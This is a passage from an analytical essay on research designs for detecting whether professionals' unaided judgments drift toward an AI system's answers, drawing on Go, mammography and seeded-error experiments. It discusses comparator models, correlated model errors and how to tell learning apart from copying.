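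After Leela's release in February 2017, the average quality of moves rose by 0.756 points of win probability. Depending on the statistical model, it rose by 0.20 to 0.27 points more among younger players than among older ones. The share of moves that matched the engine's first choice also rose more among younger players, by 3.1 percentage points. The difference was 2.5 points for matches with the engine's top three choices and 1.8 points for its top five.

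Choi and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that players had learned the engine's top-ranked moves. We would also expect roughly the same pattern from better play in general, because strong players already choose one of the top five moves much of the time and have less room to improve on that measure.

*How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, also compared countries. AlphaGo had played famous matches in South Korea and China but none in Japan. On a scale where China scored 100 for Google searches for "AlphaGo", South Korea scored 97 and Japan 5. Move quality rose by 0.23 to 0.32 points more among Chinese and Korean players than among Japanese players. Before 2017, trends were similar across the country groups and across the age groups.

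Choi and colleagues admit that they had no comparison group without engines and no record of how much any individual used one. They argue that their estimates are too low because the older players and the Japanese also had engines. They are right if the groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. If younger players would have improved faster from 2017 anyway, for instance because they played more online, the estimates could be too high.

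The two sets of results also show that such a comparison can leave out much of the improvement. If younger players improved by only about 0.2 points more than older ones, while the average improvement was 0.756, the older players must have improved by roughly 0.6 points. They may have used engines, copied moves from younger opponents or improved for another reason, and the comparison doesn't show which.

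Choi and colleagues tested whether extra practice with any program would have been enough. They found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a Go program much weaker than professional players. Chess may have been different. Choi and colleagues describe a study by Gaessler and Piezunka of about 20,000 players, which relied on the fact that chess computers reached Western Europe from 1977 but the Soviet Union only from 1989. It found that players weaker than the computers benefited from training with them.

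These comparisons make it unlikely that a trend common to all professionals explains the whole improvement in Go. They are weaker evidence of drift toward AI, because most of them measure move quality. Only the comparison by age also reports how often players' moves matched the AI's, and nobody compared the players with an engine they had not used.

### An AI the reviewers have never used

A comparator model can help researchers tell whether reviewers have moved specifically toward the software they use. In the hospital example, the researchers could also score every judgment against a program that none of the radiologists has used.

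| Rise in agreement, in percentage points | With the software in use | With the comparator model |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists who use the software | 8 | 5 |
| Radiologists who do not | 4 | 4 |
| Difference | 4 | 1 |

The users also moved one point more than the others toward a program they had never seen. A new guideline that users adopted sooner could explain this, since both programs may follow it. Subtracting that point leaves 4 − 1 = 3 points specific to the software in use. The radiologists don't need to read more films, because the researchers compare the same judgments with both programs.

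Only films on which the two programs disagree provide information about the difference between them. If both recall a patient, a radiologist who agrees with one also agrees with the other. Suppose the programs disagree on 15% of films. The users' agreement rose by three points more with their own software than with the comparator, so on those films they must now agree with their own software 10 percentage points more often, for example 60% of the time instead of 50%. (Each switch adds an agreement with their own software and removes one with the comparator, so the difference is 2 × 0.15 × 10 = 3 points.) Researchers can therefore save effort by including more films on which the programs disagree, as long as they choose them without looking at the radiologists' answers.

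The two programs should be about equally accurate. If errors are independent, a gain in a reviewer's accuracy raises her agreement with a program by

(2p_a − 1) × the gain,

where p_a is the program's accuracy. A radiologist who improves from 80% to 90% will agree with a 90% accurate program on 8 percentage points more films, but with a 75% accurate program on only 5 points more. Those are exactly the users' figures in the table, although nobody in this example has copied anything. Using κ instead of raw agreement reduces the problem but doesn't remove it entirely, because κ also depends somewhat on accuracy.

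For a comparator to be useful, new guidelines and shared textbooks should move reviewers toward both programs equally. A comparator trained on American films may not reflect a European guideline, in which case the subtraction would leave the guideline's effect in the result.

### Comparators that make the same mistakes

A comparator is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the software. Suppose the software has moved its users' judgments four points toward its own, and the comparator shares half of the habits they picked up. Their judgments will then also move two points toward the comparator's, and subtracting those two points will remove half of the real effect. The one point that the researchers subtracted in the table could have arisen this way, in which case the software's true influence might be the full four points.

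Kim and colleagues found that language models overlap a good deal in their answers. Models from the same company or with the same architecture were more alike, but models from different companies could also be very similar. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

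More accurate models also overlapped more in their wrong answers. In the set of 71 models, two models of average accuracy from different companies chose the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate, the researchers' statistical model gives about 74%. This is a particular problem for studies of drift, because a suitable comparator should be about as accurate as the software.

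*Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic model of markets for expert services, assumes that progress in AI removes errors specific to one system faster than errors shared by many. It cites an audit by Kuai and colleagues that links the overlap in errors to shared training text and to distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output. If the assumption is right, good comparators will become harder to find.

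*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The errors of each pair of models correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Some of this correlation may come from the outcomes themselves. If error is measured as the forecast minus the outcome, two forecasters who answer 50% to every question will have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any special knowledge. The human figures also come from different questions, so the gap may be smaller than it seems.

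*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) recorded which of 500 everyday calculation problems each of five models got right. The results of the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, correlated at 0.65, even though the models came from different companies. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), by contrast, the error scores of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, correlated at only 0.12 across 62 tasks, while those of a cluster of weaker models correlated at 0.90 on average. Two accurate models can therefore have quite different errors, at least on some tasks.

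Results from language models may not apply to mammography software, so researchers should run several candidate comparators on their own films and choose one that is about as accurate as the software but errs on different cases. For questions with several options, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a suitable measure. Among the cases that at least one of two models gets wrong, it takes the share on which both give the same wrong answer. It then corrects this share for the two models' error rates and for how likely models are to choose each wrong answer, estimated from the other models in the study.

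Suppose two programs each err on 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of cases and at least one is wrong on 19%. If they choose the same wrong answer half the time when both are wrong, they should share a wrong answer on about 3% of the cases where at least one errs (1/19 × 0.5). A candidate with a share of 30% or 40% would be a poor comparator. Using two or three comparators is safer than using one, because each may share different mistakes with the software.

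### Updates that change an AI's answers

Updates could provide a more specific test because they change some of an AI's answers, but not others, on a known date. If radiologists learn from the software, their unaided judgments should gradually move toward the new answers. None of the drift studies described so far tested this, so the design below is a proposal.

The researchers would run the old and new versions of the software on a large archive of films. Suppose the versions' answers differ on 120 of 2,000 films. Before the update, radiologists read a mix of films on which the answers differ and films on which they match, with the software off, and they read a similar mix a year later. Radiologists whose hospitals kept the old version do the same.

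| Agreement with the new version on the changed films | Before the update | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists who received the update | 40% | 48% |
| Radiologists who kept the old version | 41% | 43% |

The first group moved six points further toward the new answers. To detect a difference of that size reliably, each group would have to make about 2,100 judgments on changed films in each round, before allowing for similarities between one radiologist's judgments. If the first group also moved six points further toward the software on the unchanged films, something other than the update probably caused both changes.

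Shared training from years ago can't easily explain why judgments would change just after a software update and only on the kinds of film it affected. Common evidence still could, because vendors often update software to reflect a new guideline. Reverse causation is also possible if the vendor retrained the software on radiologists' recent decisions. In both cases, the radiologists' judgments may have started to change before the update, and an extra test before it could reveal that.

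The most informative films are those on which the old version was right and the new one is wrong. If users begin to make the new version's mistakes, a better guideline is unlikely to be the reason. These mistakes resemble the errors that experimenters seed in an AI's advice, but are unintentional. An update may produce only a few of them, so hospitals would probably have to combine their data.

A negative result would be hard to interpret because radiologists may keep habits they learned from the old version, and a year may be too short for them to notice that the software now treats a rare pattern differently. Researchers should check the exposure logs to see how many films with that pattern each radiologist has read since the update.

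Go researchers could try this test with existing records. Several versions of KataGo's network are available, and their top-ranked moves differ. Researchers could look for common opening positions where a new version ranks a different move first, then check whether professionals switched to that move only after the version was released. Researchers would need to know which engines the players were using at the time, because a player who studied with an older version would have had no reason to switch.

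## Telling learning from the AI apart from copying it

Suppose a randomized rollout has shown that a hospital's software changed its radiologists' unaided judgments. The radiologists may have learned from the software or copied it. A reviewer has learned from an AI if her judgment has improved and the improvement carries over to new cases, and she has copied it if she has adopted its answers whether they are right or wrong.

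Raw agreement can rise by the same amount whether a reviewer is learning from the AI or copying it, as in the two histories that both ended at 82%. To tell the two apart, researchers compare the change in agreement on cases the AI gets right with the change on cases it gets wrong. On a yes-or-no question, agreeing with a wrong answer is an error, so a reviewer who learns should agree with the AI more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. The table applies this comparison to the reviewer who starts out 80% accurate, with errors independent of the AI's.

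| Agreement with the AI | Where the AI is right | Where the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 20% |
| She learns | 90% | 10% |
| She copies | 84% | 60% |
| She loses skill | 70% | 30% |
| She learns a lot and copies a little | 91% | 19% |

The bottom row shows why the wrong cases are not enough by themselves. A simple model helps here. Suppose she takes over the AI's answer on a share c of cases and judges the rest herself with accuracy p. Her agreement is then

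c + (1 − c)p where the AI is right, and c + (1 − c)(1 − p) where it is wrong.

The two add up to 1 + c, so

c = agreement where the AI is right + agreement where it is wrong − 1.

This gives 0.44 for the reviewer who copies, as does Klein and colleagues' copying formula. It gives 0 for learning and for skill loss. For the reviewer in the bottom row it gives 0.10, although her agreement with the AI's errors has hardly changed, because the errors she picked up from the AI have replaced errors of her own.

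The model assumes that the reviewer would be equally accurate on the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong, which is often false. In the earlier example of easy and hard films, a reviewer with no exposure to the AI agrees with it on 82% of the cases it gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong, so c is 0.22. Researchers should therefore compare the change in her c with the change among colleagues who have not used the AI.

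### Errors planted on purpose

An AI's natural errors work poorly for this test because they are few and many fall on cases that people also find hard. Experimenters can avoid both problems by using seeded errors, which are mistakes deliberately added to the AI's advice, and then looking for those mistakes in people's later judgments.

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, did this in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants saw images of 2,500 dark and light cells, presented as tissue samples. If a sample had more dark cells than light ones, the patient had the disease. (Some participants got the opposite rule.) Everyone had to pass a practice round before starting.

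A supposed AI put the label "positive" or "negative" above each sample. In the first two experiments, it labelled 50 of 60 samples correctly. Its ten errors were all on samples with 40% dark cells, which it always labelled positive. People working alone got about 94% of these samples right.

The first experiment tested only reliance. With the labels on screen, 85 psychology students misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten samples, compared with 0.7 among 84 students who worked without them.

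The other two experiments removed the labels and used participants from Prolific, an online recruitment platform. In one, 100 people had the AI for 60 samples while 99 worked alone, and then both groups judged 25 samples without it. In the other, 98 people had the AI for the first 40 samples but not for the next 40, and 99 had it the other way round. The table shows how often people erred without the AI. Samples with 60% dark cells make a good comparison because they are just as mixed, but the AI labelled them correctly.

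| Errors without the AI | Samples the AI gets wrong (40% dark) | Samples the AI gets right (60% dark) |
|---|---|---|
| 199 participants: had used the AI | 18% | 2% |
| 199 participants: never used the AI | 5% | 3% |
| 197 participants: had used the AI | 33% | 1% |
| 197 participants: had not yet used the AI | 7% | 4% |

By the formula above, c is 0.16 among people who had used the AI and 0.02 among those who never had. With 197 participants, the figures are 0.32 and 0.03. This is clear evidence of copying but little help in measuring learning, since people were already right on nearly all the other samples and had almost no room to improve. Error rates on the 40% samples varied widely from person to person, with standard deviations of 31 and 38 percentage points. The averages probably combine many people who copied little with a minority who copied most of the time.

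Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have needed time to start looking carefully again after the labels were gone, or may have learned a new criterion from the AI. Carelessness alone would probably also have caused errors on the samples with 60% dark cells, but those errors did not appear.

Responses to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells also suggest that some participants had changed their criterion for separating negative from positive. The AI had never labelled these samples, and the instructions gave no answer for them. People who had used the AI classified 58% of them in the direction of its bias, compared with 43% for those who had not. With 197 participants, the figures were 74% and 53%.

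Noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough to prevent this. In the experiment with 197 people, 81% reported that the AI had made mistakes. Working alone first also gave little protection. People who had judged 40 samples correctly by themselves still misclassified 37% of the critical samples once the AI was introduced.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tests whether a warning helps. In its first experiment, 175 students used the same AI for 60 samples and then judged 25 without it. Before they started, 64 of them read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, 52 read that 80% were correct, and 59 read neither. Late in the assisted phase, students who had read about the errors followed fewer of the wrong recommendations than students who had read nothing about accuracy. When the students judged without the AI, the groups did not differ significantly.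 Every group had used the AI, so the experiment cannot show how much of the AI's bias any group kept.

Two further experiments tested a more general warning that AI can be wrong or biased. In one, with 198 participants, the warning reduced the bias they acquired. In the other, with 243 participants, the warning gave some protection, but people who had used the AI still made more errors than a group that had worked alone throughout.

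### Judging first and seeing the AI's answer afterwards

The experiments with invented tissue samples showed people the AI's label along with the sample. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), people instead judged first, so each initial answer was unaided. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and decided whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own.

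Half of the sets were more sad, but the AI called 65% of them sad because the researchers had trained it on answers from people with a slight bias in that direction, and it exaggerated that bias. Participants' initial answers were "sad" 49.9% of the time before they worked with the AI and 56.3% while they worked with it, rising to 61.4% in the last block. Learning would have kept the figure near 50%, so the shift suggests copying, even though participants gave their initial answers before seeing the AI's answer to the same set.

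People who saw other people's answers instead of the AI's showed no significant shift, but those answers were also less biased. When people saw human answers labelled as an AI's, their bias rose by 2.5 points, and when they saw the AI's answers labelled as a person's, it rose by 3.9. Both the AI's answers and the belief that answers came from an AI therefore seem to have contributed to the shift.

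Another of their experiments produced both learning and copying in the same people. The 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, then saw a program's estimate. One program was always correct, and another overestimated by about 25 points on average. After people worked with the correct program, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. After they worked with the biased one, their overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points, which means they adopted about 8% of its bias. In follow-up studies with 50 people each, both effects grew the longer people worked with the program.

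Participants thought the correct program had influenced them more, although Glickman and Sharot measured equally strong influence from both programs. A hospital that asks its radiologists whether the software has changed their judgment may therefore hear about improvements but miss harmful changes.

### From volunteers to professionals

None of these tasks is part of anyone's job. According to Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, the participants in the 2023 tissue-sample study were not experts. The dermatologist Joseph Kvedar told the magazine that the study had very limited implications for physicians, although he called the design "almost flawless" as psychology. A trained radiologist has seen thousands of confirmed cancers and may be harder to mislead. But the participants knew the correct rule and could easily apply it, while a radiologist often has no such clear rule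 for reading a film.

Evidence about professionals is less direct. Vicente and Matute describe a study by Adam and colleagues in which biased advice strongly influenced how both experts and non-experts responded to mental health emergencies. This was reliance, because the participants had the advice when they decided. Vicente and Matute also cite a 2024 case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria. This is closer to drift, but without seeded errors it is harder to tell whether the clinicians had learned from the model or copied it.

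A hospital cannot simply plant errors in the software it uses on patients to see whether radiologists copy them. A false "normal" on a real mammogram could delay a woman's treatment. Even if a second reader caught every planted error, the radiologist might carry the bias over to other patients, which is the effect the experiment is meant to detect. Telling staff that some advice is deliberately wrong would make them more cautious, so the experiment would no longer measure how they normally respond to the software.

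Researchers can seed errors in a simulation with old films, where no patient depends on the answer. But the radiologists then go back to work, and any bias the errors caused puts patients at risk unless the researchers correct it. If they correct it at the end of the session, however, they cannot measure whether it lasts for months. Inventing a disease avoids the risk but makes the radiologists' expertise irrelevant.

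### Improvement that lasts without the AI

The best evidence here that medical trainees can learn from an AI comes from He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*. They taught 576 trainees at a large Chinese teaching hospital, all new to the task, to tell malignant from benign lung nodules on CT scans. Each trainee attended a lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases, then diagnosed 30 scans, of which the AI got 25 right.

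In one of their two studies, some trainees had the AI for the first 15 scans and worked alone on the other 15. They were 87.7% accurate on those unaided scans, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had the AI, a difference of 9.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 13.8). In the other study, trainees who had seen the AI's analysis only in the workshop were later 3.2 points more accurate than those trained without it.

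The trainees improved on scans they had not seen before, so their improvement carried over to new cases, as the definition of learning requires. They had also been selective about following the AI while it was on, disagreeing with it on 76% of the scans it got wrong and only 14% of those it got right. He and colleagues suggest that being able to see the whole scan next to the AI's estimate, and being rewarded for accuracy, encouraged the trainees to think for themselves.

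Higher accuracy does not rule out copying, however. Suppose the AI was wrong on 3 of the last 15 scans. Trainees without AI experience might get 9.5 of the other 12 right and 2.2 of these 3, or 78% in all. Trainees who had practised with the AI might get 11.7 and 1.5 right, or 88%. The gain would be about the same as the observed one, but the trainees who had practised with the AI would share half of its errors, compared with about a quarter for the others. He and colleagues split the results by whether the AI was right, but only for scans on which trainees could see its answer. Splitting the unaided results the same way would show whether the trainees had learned from the AI or copied it, although with so few AI errors the result would depend heavily on which scans the AI got wrong.

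Trainees who had used the AI while diagnosing scans later made errors that varied more from one trainee to another, and majority votes by groups of three were right 93.2% of the time, compared with 82.1% for groups without AI experience. Workshop training with the AI made trainees more accurate, but it also made their errors slightly more alike than their accuracy alone would explain. The AI may have given everyone in the workshop the same habits, but those habits were not necessarily the AI's errors.

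The month-long study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* found no sign that participants learned to judge news better on their own. In each of three sessions, its 67 participants judged four news items alone, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. The conversations raised accuracy on the discussed items by about 22 points in the first session and 26 in the last. But between the first and last sessions, accuracy on items judged before the conversations fell by 6.8 points, a decline that could be due to chance. Accuracy on the new items judged afterward fell by 15.3 points over the same period, almost entirely because participants missed more fabricated stories.

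Before the study began, the researchers removed the six items that the chatbot misclassified. If the chatbot was right on all the others, participants' unaided agreement with it was the same as their accuracy, so the fall in their unaided accuracy was also a fall in agreement with the chatbot, the opposite of drift toward AI. Removing those items also made it impossible to test whether participants copied the chatbot's errors. The study had no group that judged the same items without a chatbot, so tiredness or harder items may explain some of the decline.

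The results may differ because of what people could see for themselves. Nodules look much alike from one scan to the next, and the AI pointed out which features to look at. The chatbot often relied on web searches about a particular story, and knowing that one photograph is fake does not help much in judging another. The studies differ in too many other ways to test this explanation.

### A sound rule with bad exceptions

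A reviewer can learn from the AI and copy it at the same time by adopting a rule that is usually right. Suppose the software clears every mammogram on which the only finding is a lump with smooth edges. Of 1,000 such mammograms, 950 show harmless lumps and 50 show cancers, so the rule is right 95% of the time. After a year of working with the software, a radiologist also comes to trust smooth edges as a sign that a lump is harmless. The table shows how she might judge 1,000 new mammograms, depending on what she took from the software.

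| | Harmless lumps she clears | Cancers she clears | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she used the software | 70% | 20% | 70.5% |
| She remembers its answers to particular films | 70% | 20% | 70.5% |
| She takes over the whole rule | 90% | 80% | 86.5% |
| She learns the rule and its exceptions | 90% | 16% | 89.7% |

If she takes over the whole rule, her accuracy on new films rises by 16 points, which is learning by any ordinary measure. But she now wrongly clears 40 of the 50 cancers instead of 10, and the software clears the same 40. She would not have made the additional errors without the software, yet she can't have copied its answers to these films because she never saw them. The result has features of both learning and copying.

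Accuracy can also hide an increase in harm. If a missed cancer does 50 times as much harm as a needless recall, as in the earlier example, the harm from her decisions rises from 785 units (285 needless recalls and 10 missed cancers) to 2,095 (95 needless recalls and 40 missed cancers).

Random test cases will rarely reveal this. If one film in ten shows a smooth lump and one in twenty of those is a cancer, a set of 50 films will usually contain no exception. Researchers need transfer cases, which are new cases where the rule gives the wrong answer. They can find such cases by running the reference model on old films with known outcomes, looking for a feature that many of its errors share, and selecting other films with that feature. They should also include equally difficult films on which the rule is right. Otherwise, a radiologist who has become more reluctant to recall anyone would look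 as if she had adopted the rule.

Radiologists who have never used the software should read the same films for comparison. Cancers with smooth edges probably mislead many people, and some textbooks may teach the rule that smooth edges suggest a benign growth.

The tissue-sample experiments contain a simple version of this design. A person who called a sample positive unless light cells clearly outnumbered dark ones would have matched the AI on all 60 samples and been right on 50 of them. This rule gave wrong answers only on the samples with 40% dark cells, so those samples could distinguish people who followed it from people who judged correctly.

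A reviewer may also learn a cruder rule than the AI uses. Suppose the AI clears smooth lumps unless they have grown since the last film, and a radiologist notices only the smooth edges. She will clear smooth lumps that have grown, which the AI would recall. The AI has made her judgment worse, but agreement scores alone would make her look more independent, because she now disagrees with it more often on these films. Researchers should therefore include transfer cases on which the AI departs from the cruder rule.

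### When nobody knows the right answer yet

The right-case/wrong-case test requires knowing when the AI was wrong. Researchers can sometimes wait for the outcome, as He and colleagues did with nodules. They counted a nodule as benign only if it had shown no significant change in three years of follow-up, and confirmed every malignant one by examining tissue after surgery. A bank can likewise wait to see whether borrowers repay. But it doesn't learn whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, so if the loan officer and the AI both wrongly reject someone, nobody will find out.

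Outcomes can also mislead because a sound loan may fail for reasons that nobody could have foreseen. Suppose the AI is right about 90% of borrowers, but chance reverses the outcome for 20% of all borrowers. The AI will seem wrong on 26% of loans, though it was actually right on about 70% of those. If a loan officer learns and her accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, her agreement with the AI on these apparent errors rises from 62% to 65%. Under the simple test, this rise would look like copying even though it came from learning. Researchers need to estimate how much outcomes depend on chance before they interpret a rise of a few points.

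Other judgments, such as whether a research proposal is original, may never have an outcome to check them against. The judgment of a panel of experts who have not used the AI can then substitute for the correct answer. If a reviewer starts accepting proposals that the AI accepts but the panel rejects, she has moved away from her peers and toward the AI, which is a reason to suspect copying.

A panel's disagreement with a reviewer is not proof that she copied the AI, because the AI may have taught her something the panel does not know. A panel of Go professionals who had never seen anything like AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol could easily have marked it as a mistake. Go players could test the idea in games and see who won, but reviewers of research proposals have no comparable test. If the panel is evenly divided, its verdict does not help either, and it is better to report how far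 the reviewer moved than to call her right or wrong.

An experiment can reveal some copying even if researchers don't know the right answers. They could randomly assign reviewers to two groups, give the groups AIs that recommend opposite answers on the same yes-or-no cases, and later have both groups judge similar new cases without AI. Suppose one group's AI favoured a certain kind of proposal, and acceptance of such proposals later rises by 10 percentage points in that group and falls by 10 in the other. One of the groups must then have moved away from the right answer. This only works if the question has a right answer. If equally good reviewers can reasonably value originality and reliability differently, both groups may have changed their priorities instead.

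Outside such experiments, researchers may be able to show that the AI moved a reviewer's judgments toward its own. But they cannot tell whether she has learned something or only adopted the AI's opinion if there is no later outcome to check her judgments against and unexposed experts disagree among themselves. Her own explanation may not settle the question, since the people in the dot experiment misjudged how much each program had influenced them.
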